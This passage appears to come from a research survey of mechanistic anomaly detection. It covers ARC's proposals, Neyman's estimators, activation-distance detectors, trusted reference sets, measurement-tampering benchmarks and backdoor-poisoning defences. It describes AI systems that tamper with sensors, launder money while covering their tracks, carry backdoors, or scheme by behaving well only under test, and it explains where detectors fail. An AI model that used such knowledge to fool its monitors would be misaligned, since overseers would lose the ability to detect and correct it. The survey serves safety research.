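| 0.00005 | All four reasons | None | 0% |
| 0.001 | All four; all except tampering | Tampering | 0.01% |
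| 0.1 | Every set with the first two reasons | Guard, tampering | 10% |

When reasons never overlap, the rule reduces to flagging any reason whose share of the behaviour is $\varepsilon$ or less. In this example, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.0001 and below 0.0999.

The rule is deliberately cautious. It catches every output that comes from a bad reason if the bad reasons total at most $\varepsilon$, because the set of all good reasons is then plausibly good and cannot explain such an output. It also flags any reason missing from the trusted explanation, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. But if tampering made up 0.2% of the trusted set and the defender chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ (0.1%), the rule would treat tampering as normal.

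This caution causes false alarms. In ARC's extreme example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence. Each reason is as rare as tampering is allowed to be, so the rule flags them all. Merely describing the model in more detail can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose we divide the nights with no attempted theft into 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of 0.0006. The model hasn't changed, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the rule now flags all of those nights, which are 60% of the trusted inputs.

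ARC considered false alarms of this kind mild and manageable. One remedy is to use a smaller $\varepsilon$, which requires a cleaner trusted set. The other is to have the AI produce plans that rely on the various reasons in roughly their normal proportions. A rare reason should stay rare among these plans, so a set of plans that all relied on it would stand out even if a single such plan did not.

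In a real network, the reasons overlap and interact. ARC's general rule starts from a full explanation $\pi$ of the trusted behaviour and considers "sub-explanations", which keep only some of the mechanisms in $\pi$. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. The detector again searches for the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the new output least well.

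This only works if the choice of sub-explanations is restricted. If the sub-explanation "the usual mechanisms, except on $x^*$" were allowed, it would explain all the trusted behaviour, because $x^*$ isn't in the trusted set, but nothing about $x^*$. Such a sub-explanation exists for every new input, so the detector would flag every new input. ARC wanted choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases. Leaving out "the thief gives up at the lock" removes the explanation for one new input, but also for 30% of the trusted ones, so it can't be left out just to flag a particular input.

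ARC's post describes the opposite danger, that cherry-picked reasons can always explain a given case. A detector that looked for the most favourable sub-explanation would have that problem, but this one looks for the least favourable. Both kinds of detector need the restriction, which ARC did not define exactly.

### Using two sensors to allow a new defence

The epsilon rule also flags a clever new defence that the owner would want. ARC's two-sensor proposal changes the rule to avoid flagging such a defence. The behaviour to explain is now that the camera and the pressure plate both register an undisturbed diamond. A sub-explanation must still cover $1-\varepsilon$ of this behaviour on the trusted set, and it must also explain each of the two readings separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector picks the one that explains least of the agreement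 between the readings.

Covariance, a statistic for how much two quantities vary together, can measure the agreement. Suppose that on trusted inputs, variation in whether the diamond is safe contributes 0.25 to the covariance of the two readings, and variation in tampering contributes 0.0001. A sub-explanation must include the first contribution but can omit the second, which is only 0.04% of the total.

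Now suppose a thief tampers with both sensors. To explain each reading, the sub-explanation has to include the thief's effects on the camera and the plate. It can still leave out how tampering contributes to the covariance, so it doesn't explain why the readings agree, and the detector flags the input. If the AI stops the thief instead, the sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to a safe diamond to explain either reading. It already has to include the link from a safe diamond to the sensors' agreement. Together, these links explain both the readings and their agreement, so the detector doesn't flag the input.

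For this to work, an explanation must have separate parts for "the thief affects both sensors" and "the thief makes the sensors agree". ARC thought this plausible for cumulant propagation, a method that computes means, variances, covariances and higher-order statistics layer by layer through a network. The explanation must also already contain the link from the new defence to a safe diamond, which is a hard requirement to meet if the trusted set included no robberies.

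### Neyman's circuit

Neyman gives a small example, a circuit $C$ that takes three positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs 1 if $\max(a,b) = \max(b,c)$. The circuit can output 1 for two reasons. Usually, $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, so both maxima equal $b$. Much more rarely, $a$ and $c$ happen to be equal and $b$ is smaller than both.

If the numbers run from 1 to 100, there are a million possible inputs. The usual reason covers 338,350 of them and the rare one 4,950, so the usual reason accounts for 98.6% of the cases where the output is 1. For example:

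- (30, 70, 50) gives 1 for the usual reason, since both maxima are 70;
- (70, 30, 70) gives 1 for the rare reason, and again both maxima are 70;
- (70, 30, 50) gives 0, since the maxima are 70 and 50.

Testing the circuit on random inputs would show that it outputs 1 about 34% of the time, but not why. Neyman instead imagines an estimator $G$ that receives a circuit and a list of formal arguments about it, and estimates the output using only those arguments. Let $\pi$ be the proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $b \geq a$ and $b \geq c$. Then we would want

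$$G(C[30,70,50] \mid \pi) = 1, \qquad G(C[70,30,70] \mid \pi) \approx 0.$$

The circuit outputs 1 both times, but $\pi$ leads us to expect this only in the first case, so the second output is anomalous. Running the circuit would give the right answer for both inputs, but it would remove the difference that the test relies on. $G$ must therefore use only the arguments it receives.

This makes "the same reason" relative to a list of arguments. If we added a second argument that the circuit outputs 1 whenever $a = c$, the estimate for (70, 30, 70) would rise to 1 and the input would no longer count as anomalous. Both reasons apply to (30, 70, 30), which counts as normal because $\pi$ alone is enough to explain the output.

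Neyman extends the idea to a neural network $N$ whose outputs receive a score from a reward model $R$. Suppose $N$ is a financial assistant, and $R$ rewards it for making a profit after a basic check that its actions were legal. On the trusted inputs $D$, the assistant earns high rewards by trading well. On a new input it might earn an equally high reward by laundering money and covering its tracks. Let $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ be arguments that lead $G$ to expect the high average reward on $D$. The test is to compare the actual reward on $x^*$ with

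$$G\big(R(x^*, N(x^*)) \mid \varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m\big).$$

If the actual reward is high and the estimate is low, the assistant earned the reward for a different reason. Finding the arguments is in general as hard as finding mathematical proofs, but Neyman hopes that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train networks, could learn them while the network is being trained. One could also adjust the arguments for each new input, looking for a version that still explains the rewards on $D$ but predicts a low reward on $x^*$. This is close to the epsilon rule, and Neyman warns that, as with that rule, too much adjustment makes every input look anomalous.

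The main obstacle is that nobody has a satisfactory $G$. Neyman considers three properties that it should have:

- **Linearity.** If we fix one input bit to 0 and then to 1, the average of the two estimates equals the estimate for the whole circuit.
- **Respect for proofs.** We can turn any proof about how often a circuit outputs 1 into an argument that the estimate has to obey.
- **0-1 boundedness.** An estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1 always lies between 0 and 1.

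Neyman found an efficient algorithm with the first two properties, up to a small error. But no efficient algorithm can have all three unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The proof uses logical formulas made of $k$ clauses with three variables each. The input specifies whether each variable is negated, so one circuit covers a whole family of formulas. This circuit outputs 1 on exactly $(7/8)^k$ of its inputs, and a short proof of that fact fixes the average estimate at that value. Further short proofs show that the output is 0 whenever a particular clause fails. No estimate can be negative, so the estimate for each of those inputs must be exactly 0. The estimates for the remaining inputs must then account for the whole average, and since none can exceed 1, they must all be exactly 1. The estimator would therefore be right about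 every input, and by linearity it could count the solutions of any formula in the family, which computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do.

An anomaly detector could probably still work with an estimated probability of −0.2. Irrelevant arguments can also change the estimates, which is a more serious problem. In one of Neyman's examples, a version of the algorithm has no information about three circuits and estimates 1/2 for each. After it receives facts about a fourth circuit that would hold whatever the first three were, its estimate for the first circuit changes to 14/25. A detector with this flaw could flag an input because of an argument unrelated to that input.

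ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises a question that even a good definition of "the same reason" would leave open. Efficiency matters because a test that takes too long to run is no use for planning.

### A subgraph that no longer suffices

Jenner's account applies the idea behind the toy vault model to any network, without needing formal arguments. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are intermediate values and whose edges show which values feed into which. An explanation is a subgraph that is enough to account for the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. The detector flags a new input if some value in the subgraph no longer follows from the earlier values in it.

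One could search for a subgraph that does well under causal scrubbing on trusted inputs, then flag inputs on which it does much worse. Jenner noted that choosing which subgraphs to search and searching them efficiently are both hard.

To apply this account to Neyman's circuit, suppose the trusted set contains only inputs where $b$ is the largest number. A subgraph with just the edges from $b$ to the two maxima is then sufficient. For (70, 30, 70), this subgraph predicts that both maxima are 30, but both are actually 70, so the detector flags the input. The detector has to compare these intermediate values because the subgraph still predicts the correct output, since 30 equals 30.

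If the ordinary inputs also include some on which the circuit outputs 0, such as (70, 30, 50), the subgraph needs the edges from $a$ and $c$ as well to explain them, which makes it the whole circuit. Nothing is left outside it, so (70, 30, 70) passes as normal. Neyman's argument $\pi$ doesn't have this problem because it includes a condition on the inputs, whereas a subgraph is only a set of parts of the network. The subgraph account can separate two reasons only if they use different parts. It would fail on the Carmichael numbers in the same way, since the prime test goes through the same kind of steps for them as for primes.

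### Improbable activations

Most experiments don't try to explain the trusted behaviour at all. They use an activation distance like the one from the quirky-model experiments. If $h(x)$ is a layer's activations on input $x$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted activations, the anomaly score is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)}$$

This is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution to the trusted activations and flagging inputs whose activations would be improbable under it. The implied definition is that an output has the usual reason if the activations behind it look like the trusted ones. (Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution implies a different definition, based on how losses respond to changes in the parameters.)

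The method assumes that a different mechanism changes the activations at the chosen layer, and that harmless new inputs change them less. Both assumptions can fail in Neyman's circuit. Suppose the activations are the two maxima, and the trusted inputs are again those where $b$ is largest. The activations are the same for (30, 70, 50) and (70, 30, 70), so no score computed from them can separate the usual reason from the rare one. On the trusted inputs, both maxima average about 75, with a standard deviation of about 19. For the harmless input (2, 3, 1), both maxima are 3, which is about 3.7 standard deviations below the average, so a detector with its threshold at three standard deviations would flag it.

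| Input | Reason for the output of 1 | Neyman's estimator with $\pi$ | Subgraph with only the edges from $b$ | Distance of the two maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 70, 50) | Usual | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (70, 30, 70) | Rare | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| (2, 3, 1) | Usual | Passes | Passes | Flags |

The choice of layer matters too. If we use the inputs as activations, $b - a$ is −40 for (70, 30, 70). On the trusted inputs it averages 37 with a standard deviation of 24, so this input is now more than three standard deviations from the mean and gets flagged. But running the detector on the inputs is ordinary out-of-distribution detection.

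A large network has far more activations than this circuit, and a different mechanism will often detectably affect some of them. This would explain why these detectors can do well on quirky models. Jenner described methods that ignore the network's structure as arguably unprincipled, but expected them to be strong baselines.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi (2025), a former member of ARC's theory team, gives the most detailed criticism of ARC's programme in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. One objection is that no definition of "the usual reason" seems to classify all cases correctly. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted set, to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down before they can leave with it. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a definition could count this as the diamond staying safe for the usual reason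 and still count camera tampering as a different reason.

Matolcsi's colleagues agreed with him that a detector based only on examples would raise some false alarms in such situations, but they disagreed about how often. He expected an alarm whenever a thief brought a slightly different type of drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He added that the disagreement might not be meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms one could count.

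ARC often avoided the problem by working on a simpler case called safe distillation. A trusted model T answers questions correctly but very slowly, and a faster and smarter model U learns to give the same answers. U might behave well only during training. An anomaly is then an input on which U's answer differs from T's, and the task is to detect this in about the time U takes, without running T. This isn't obviously impossible, because U has learned to solve the same problems and some part of it may contain the answer T would give.

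Matolcsi accepted that this makes the definition clear, but he didn't see how T could help build the detector. The vague plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role. If U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by searching through every possible continuation, the two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine any correspondence between the network's activations and the steps of that search. He was nearly as pessimistic about a U that answers in one pass through the network and a T that reasons at length in text, especially if either can search the web or consult people. He concluded that solving the simpler case would probably require solving the general one.

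For the general case, ARC had a newer proposal, which Matolcsi regarded as a descendant of the two-sensor idea. It relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If the AI protects the diamond honestly and we remove half of its actions, the thief may succeed, but then all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the AI tampers with two cameras and we remove one of those actions, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't. So we could use the predictor to find what the cameras would show for various subsets of the planned actions, and reject the plan if any subset gives an inconsistent picture.

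Matolcsi thought this clever and possibly useful, but had four doubts:

- Nobody knew how to do it in a principled way, and it had little connection to heuristic explanations. One could simply delete or alter parts of a plan at random, without any theory of explanation.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. He thought an efficient search could probably deal with this.
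- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Removing part of that plan would probably make the whole scheme succeed or fail, with no inconsistent picture in between.
- A thief might also try to tamper with the cameras. If the AI honestly defends all of them and we remove half of its actions, the thief gets to half of the cameras and the pictures disagree. The detector then rejects an honest plan.

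As he understood it, ARC's answer to hired tampering was to remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera", instead of physical actions. He couldn't see how this would work in general, because an explanation of an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and it is unclear what picture would result from removing those. ARC acknowledged a weakness in the case of the thief who tampers and had no solution.

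Matolcsi also doubted that any boundary separates a scheming model's betrayal from its earlier good behaviour without causing many false alarms. Xu and Jenner had described where such a boundary might lie, but nobody has shown that a detector could find it. His main worry was that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has since shifted its main effort to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. A 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains how this is supposed to make AI systems safer. Researchers would monitor a model's training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model until the estimate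 is acceptably low. The overview gives one researcher's view, not an official position.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which ARC explains as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The overview illustrates this by estimating the average, over all numbers up to $2^{30}$ (roughly a billion), of a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. If we check 1,000 of the numbers and their values add up to 20, ordinary sampling gives 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the values are +1 half the time and unrelated to each other, so the unchecked numbers contribute zero and the result is $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. Not treating tested behaviour as a guide to the rest makes sense for a model that may behave well only while people are testing it. However, ARC has no clear definition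 of "mechanistic" either, according to the overview.

This plan needs a way to recognise a catastrophe and an estimate of how often one will happen. It doesn't need a definition of "the same reason", and the overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Its author thinks that a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, where it earns high scores in ways they didn't intend. But the author can't explain how the detector would work, and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either. So far "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Many at ARC remain optimistic, but the problem is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, aims to propose conjectures whose proof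 or refutation would count as progress on the problem.

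## The trusted reference set

Under every definition in the previous section, the detector compares new inputs with a trusted set, so if people trust the wrong inputs, it learns the wrong standard for what is normal.

### Correct outputs and normal mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires knowing that the model produced its outputs on trusted inputs by its normal mechanism, but checking those outputs shows only whether they are correct. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that in practice nobody would have labels showing whether an example triggers a mechanism that tracks the truth. They suggested trusting easy examples, because people can verify whether the model told the truth on them.

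The quirky addition models show why this isn't enough. Given "23 + 45 = 99", such a model should answer "False" for Alice because the sum is 68, and "False" for Bob because his rule accepts only 78. Suppose we have 1,000 easy sums, half with each name, and Bob's rule gives the right answer on half of his. If we trust every sum the model judged correctly, we keep 500 of Alice's and 250 of Bob's. A third of the trusted set then comes from the mechanism we wanted to detect, even though we checked every answer without error.

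The quirky-model experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters know which name is in each prompt and put only Alice's questions in the trusted set. The defender in these experiments therefore knows more than they could learn by checking answers.

A trusted set can also contain wrong answers, because mistakes by the usual mechanism count as normal. When Keenan and colleagues compare a test image with trusted ones, they use the model's predicted label for each image, even if that label is wrong. They could be sure that their trusted images did not trigger the backdoor, but only because the backdoor was planted and its trigger was known.

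### Where trusted inputs come from

One source is expensive human checking. Jenner imagines a small company run entirely by AIs, with a human auditor who checks that they do nothing illegal. For a while, people could monitor the company in far more detail than they could afford permanently, and trust the audits from that period if they are sure that no AI tried to fool the auditor. The resulting reference set can cover most of the company's ordinary business, but it leaves out activities whose legality even a detailed audit cannot establish, and anything that didn't come up during that period.

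Simple cases, such as vault plans that people wrote themselves, are an easier source of trusted examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes how such cases could arise during training. Developers might first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. People understand the AI's actions in the first stage well enough to rule out tampering. During reinforcement learning, it may find strategies that people can't follow, and a trusted set from the first stage would leave these out.

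Ordinary training data is the easiest source to obtain. It is plentiful and varied, and often resembles the inputs the model will receive later. But nobody has established why the model behaved well on it. A model may also process its training examples differently from new ones, so a detector could flag new examples as anomalous just because they are new. Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their trusted images from data that the model had not trained on.

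The amount of checking required depends on how many trusted inputs a detector needs. On one backdoored image classifier, a version of Keenan and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 helped little. However, the method also needs a separate collection of trusted inputs to guide its changes to the model's parameters. In their standard set-up for this type of image, that collection had 2,500 images. For language models, they used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 to guide the parameter changes. A defender who had to check every input by hand would therefore have to check far more than 50.

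### Covering normal inputs or generalising to them

Sometimes the trusted set covers the normal inputs that the model will later receive. In other cases, it contains only easier ones, and the detector has to generalise to harder inputs without flagging them all. In a follow-up post, Jenner and his collaborators listed this distribution shift among the main ways detection problems differ in difficulty, and called for research on which differences matter most.

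Jenner argued that detection with good coverage is already useful, mainly against rare failures with very high stakes. If people can verify, with enough effort, that no tampering occurred in a given case, they might be able to build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is practical. Novelties would then be rare enough for people to investigate them all, so the detector wouldn't have to distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones. This argument requires that people can settle the cases in principle. The trusted set saves them from having to check every later input as carefully.

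If people can't settle the harder cases, however much effort they spend, the trusted set can't cover those cases well. The detector must then treat a complicated plan that involves no tampering as normal, although nothing like it appears in the trusted set, and still flag a complicated plan that does involve tampering. Trusted data alone cannot determine how to do this. In the trusted set, there was a diamond whenever the camera showed one, so "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" fit the data equally well. They differ only on inputs that nobody can check.

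A commenter objected that, in Jenner's toy vault model, the simplest explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted inputs might describe a system that only predicts what the camera will show. That explanation would work just as well on tampered inputs, so the detector would have nothing to flag. Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty the post had glossed over, and that something more is needed. Interpretability could help, if people could recognise the parts of the model that represent the camera. The alternative is an assumption about which of the two patterns a network will tend to learn. ARC's two-sensor proposal is an attempt to make such an assumption work for tampering. Jenner considered approaches like this speculative, but more promising than hoping that ordinary training would make the model generalise correctly.

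### EleutherAI's difficulty split

The quirky-model experiments test generalisation from easy to hard questions. Each question set has its own measure of difficulty. For addition, it is the size of the smaller number, and for the population questions, which ask whether a city has more inhabitants than a given figure, smaller cities count as harder. Johnston and colleagues divided the questions as follows:

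| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Below the 25th percentile of the whole question set | Above the 75th percentile |
| Names | First four Alice-like names | Last twelve Alice-like and last twelve Bob-like names |
| Source | Questions used to fine-tune the model | Questions held out from fine-tuning |

The two sets share no names or questions, and neither contains questions of medium difficulty. A normal test input therefore differs from the trusted ones in its difficulty, its name and whether the model trained on it. The model did train on hard questions and on all the names, so these are new only to the detector. Scoring the same detectors on easy held-out questions with the twelve test names would help isolate the effect of difficulty.

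In two question sets, splitting by difficulty also unintentionally separated true statements from false ones. In SciQ, the school-science set, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. In Population, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions in a sample chosen like the trusted set, and for none of her hard ones. This is probably because Population measures difficulty by city size. Large cities count as easy and usually exceed the figure in the question, while small cities count as hard and usually don't.

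Such a label shift can greatly distort an activation distance. Suppose one direction in the activations represents the model's answer, with "true" at +1 and "false" at −1. In a balanced trusted set, this direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a "false" answer is one standard deviation from the mean. If the trusted answers are all "true", with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a "false" answer is 20 standard deviations from the mean. The detector will then give a normal "false" answer a very high anomaly score.

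The shift can reverse the ranking. On hard SciQ statements, Alice's correct answer is almost always "false", which is new to the detector. When Bob's rule disagrees, it gives "true", which is familiar. A detector that responded only to the answer would score Bob as more normal than Alice. If Bob disagreed on half the statements and Alice always answered "false", the detector's AUROC would be 0.25. An AUROC near 0.5 on SciQ could mean that the detector found no difference in mechanism, or that it found one but the shift in answers cancelled it out.

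| Questions | Base model | Mean AUROC over detectors | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Mistral 7B | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| Population | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| SciQ | Mistral 7B | 0.524 | 0.642 |
| Sentiment | Mistral 7B | 0.488 | 0.760 |

(Llama is missing for SciQ because it never learned to answer differently for Bob.)

These results don't show a simple relationship between the shift and detection. On population, which had the most extreme shift, detectors did very well with Mistral but no better than chance with Llama. Detection was also poor on the sentiment questions, whose answers shifted much less. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on those questions at layer 16, the trusted and test inputs did not separate at all, and neither did the normal and anomalous ones. SciQ could therefore be difficult for the same unknown reason as sentiment, so the low scores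 on it are not good evidence that detectors fail to generalise from easy to hard science questions.

The Population result on Mistral is more informative, because it shows that a detector can rank inputs well even when every normal answer has changed. But AUROC only compares test inputs with each other, so it stays the same if the shift raises all their scores equally, even though a threshold set on the trusted data may then flag every input. Johnston and colleagues kept both question sets to see how a shift would affect detectors, but described this shift as extreme and unintended.

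### Redwood Research's measurement-tampering data

In a benchmark by Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, each input $x$ describes a situation, and several yes-or-no measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are meant to show whether a desired outcome $y$ occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements from the description. On trusted inputs, every measurement equals $y$, but untrusted inputs are harder and their measurements may be wrong. When all the measurements are positive, the input is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it didn't. A good detector separates the two without flagging real positives just because they lie outside the trusted distribution.

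Their simplest dataset consists of short Python programs that simulate the vault as a list, which starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and then the program measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements, so all three still come out positive after the robber removes the diamond.

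The actions come from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones. Roger and colleagues chose the easy templates so that they never lead to tampering, and built the trusted programs only from them. Half of the 5,000 trusted programs end with the diamond gone and every measurement negative. "Trusted" therefore means the measurements match the facts, whether the outcome is good or bad. In ARC's version of the vault with no attempted robberies, by contrast, a detector never learns what a correctly reported theft looks like.

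| Dataset | What the model reads | Trusted inputs | Trusted share of training data | Fakes among untrusted inputs with all measurements positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Programs acting on the vault | Only easy actions | 20% | 20% |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | Stories in simple language from a narrower set of prompts | 11% | about 45% |
| Text properties | A text and rules for revising it | Separate conditions and no tampering rules | 25% | about 9% |
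| Function correctness | A function and its test cases | Functions of at most four lines | 10% | about 11% |

The function dataset shows how much work it can take to keep a trusted set clean. Short functions can pass tests for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a function that should add two numbers only doubles the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues removed every function of four lines or fewer that was wrong but passed at least some of its tests. They could do this because they could tell which functions were correct. An overseer who couldn't would have to find these functions by inspection, or would trust them by mistake.

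The benchmark also shows that a classifier trained on trusted inputs can generalise in the wrong direction. The measurements and the outcome agree on these inputs, and the hope is that the classifier will follow the outcome when they disagree. Roger and colleagues expected this to work if the shift is not too large and the outcome is easier to compute than the measurements. On the generated stories, however, classifiers trained this way on top of the measurement predictor had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes as more genuine than real ones. The untrusted stories may have contributed to this, since they include AIs that really reach the profit target through hacking, identity theft or forgery, which can sound like tampering.

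Roger and colleagues also tried to supply the missing assumption with a method called exclusion fine-tuning. It assumes that the model computes whether the outcome occurred, separately computes any evidence of tampering, and uses both to predict the measurements. They trained the model to predict the individual measurements on every input, but trained its overall prediction, that all the measurements are positive, only on trusted inputs and on untrusted inputs with at least one negative measurement. This overall prediction never has to account for successful tampering, so the model might base it on the outcome alone. The method performed poorly on the generated stories, and simpler baselines beat it on the function data. For the datasets where their methods failed, Roger and colleagues left open whether the assumption is wrong for these models or the datasets are unlike real tampering.

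### Anomalies in the trusted set

So far, the trusted set has contained only normal behaviour. The third of Bob's answers in the addition example shows how anomalies could get in, and ARC's epsilon rule allows for a few of them. Keenan and colleagues tested how anomalies in the trusted set affect functional attribution. They used an image classifier with a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the picture, and added images with a trigger to the trusted set. They compared three ways of combining a new image's correlations with the trusted images: averaging over all trusted images, averaging within each class and taking the highest result, and a variant that also penalises differences in scale.

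| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all images | Best class average | Scale-sensitive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because they engage a different mechanism and don't make the backdoor in the test images look familiar. With the same trigger, performance fell gradually. Keenan and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to realistic levels of contamination, but this seems a little generous. At 5% contamination, the best-class version ranked 12.2% of pairs wrongly, up from 0.3%. The test also covered only one attack on one dataset, and checking outputs alone could leave far more than 5% contamination.

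The best-class version may have suffered most because contamination can concentrate in one class. With 2,500 trusted images in ten classes, each class has about 250, and 5% contamination means 125 triggered images. If all 125 were grouped under the label that the backdoor produces, they would make up about a third of that group. Although this version did best with a perfect trusted set, it also did worst when Keenan and colleagues added strong random noise to the trusted images. Its AUROC fell to 0.717, while simple averaging stayed at 0.985.

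An activation distance can suffer more, because the contamination changes both the mean and the covariance. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and anomalous ones are shifted by $\delta$ along it. If a fraction $c$ of the trusted set is anomalous, its mean moves to $c\delta$ and its variance grows to $1 + c(1-c)\delta^2$. A typical anomaly is then

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + c(1-c)\,\delta^2}}$$

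standard deviations from the mean. For $\delta = 10$, this gives the distances in the table below. The last column shows the approximate AUROC if the detector measures distance over 1,000 independent directions and the anomalies differ in only this one.

| Contamination | Distance of a typical anomaly | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.60 |
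| One third | 1.4 | 0.51 |

A larger shift $\delta$ increases the distance, but the distance always stays below $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$, which is about 4.4 for 5% contamination. The example is artificial, since real anomalies usually affect more than one direction, but it shows that a few anomalies can hide others of the same kind.

### Defences without a trusted set

Researchers who study poisoned training data often have no trusted set, so they have developed ways to reduce this problem. An attacker adds some images with a trigger and a false label to a large training set, and the defender has to find them without knowing that any particular image is clean. To make this possible, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) assumes that the images with the affected label form a large clean group and a small corrupted one, and that the averages of these groups are far apart compared with the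 spread within them. The defender then treats what most of the data have in common as normal.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, built on this assumption. Their defence works in five steps:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data and record its activations for each training image.
2. Identify the label that the attacker targeted, and reduce that label's activations to fewer dimensions.
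3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small corrupted group.
4. Rescale the data so that the clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes the corrupted ones stand out.
5. Remove the images with the highest outlier scores and train a new network on the rest.

The robust estimate greatly improved detection in one test, where an attacker added 125 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine pictures of deer. Hayase and colleagues caught 124 of the poisoned images when they rescaled the data with the robust estimate, but only 51 when they used the ordinary covariance. The ordinary covariance includes the poisoned images, which makes them harder to detect, much as contamination hides anomalies in the example above.

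The defender has to estimate what fraction of the images are poisoned, and the method removes 1.5 times that fraction. With 125 poisoned images, it also removes at least 60 clean ones. This hardly matters when cleaning a training set, but it would matter more if each removal meant rejecting someone's request. The defender also needs the poisoned training data, whereas Keenan and colleagues' defender has only the trained model and some trusted inputs.

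Assuming that anomalies are rare does not fully replace a trusted set. If Bob's answers made up 60% of the data, a method that treats the majority as normal would flag Alice's. Without trusted examples, a method might also mistake a rare harmless group for a corrupted one. Johnston and colleagues worked in the opposite setting to SPECTRE's, with a trusted set and anomalies that were not rare. Their quantum entropy detector uses SPECTRE's outlier score but rescales the data with the covariance of the trusted set.

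SPECTRE removed the backdoor in every attack for which Hayase and colleagues retrained a network on the cleaned data, but it has not always worked elsewhere. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned samples on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on the CIFAR-10 images shown for comparison, and its accuracy on a third dataset, STL10, never exceeded 50%. SPECTRE wasn't designed for distillation, but the result suggests that poisoned data don't always form a clearly separate group.

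### Trusted data from a scheming model

A scheming model makes trusted inputs even harder to choose, because people may carefully check all its outputs in training and find them correct. The "trusted" data are then just normal training data, trusted only in the sense that the model did not attempt a takeover on those inputs.

This rules out some defences that work against backdoors. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on trusted data is a decent defence, because the model may forget its response to the trigger. Fine-tuning a schemer on trusted data only repeats the training in which it already behaved well. Backdoored models are also trained to misbehave on certain inputs, whereas a schemer might misbehave for the first time when it sees an opportunity. Jenner and his collaborators therefore suggested that adversarial examples, or inputs on which a pattern learned in training stops holding, might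 be better test cases.

A trusted set can include many situations where a takeover would fail, but it can't cover those where one would succeed, because people can't safely collect examples of them. Developers can stage fake opportunities, but the model may recognise them as fake.

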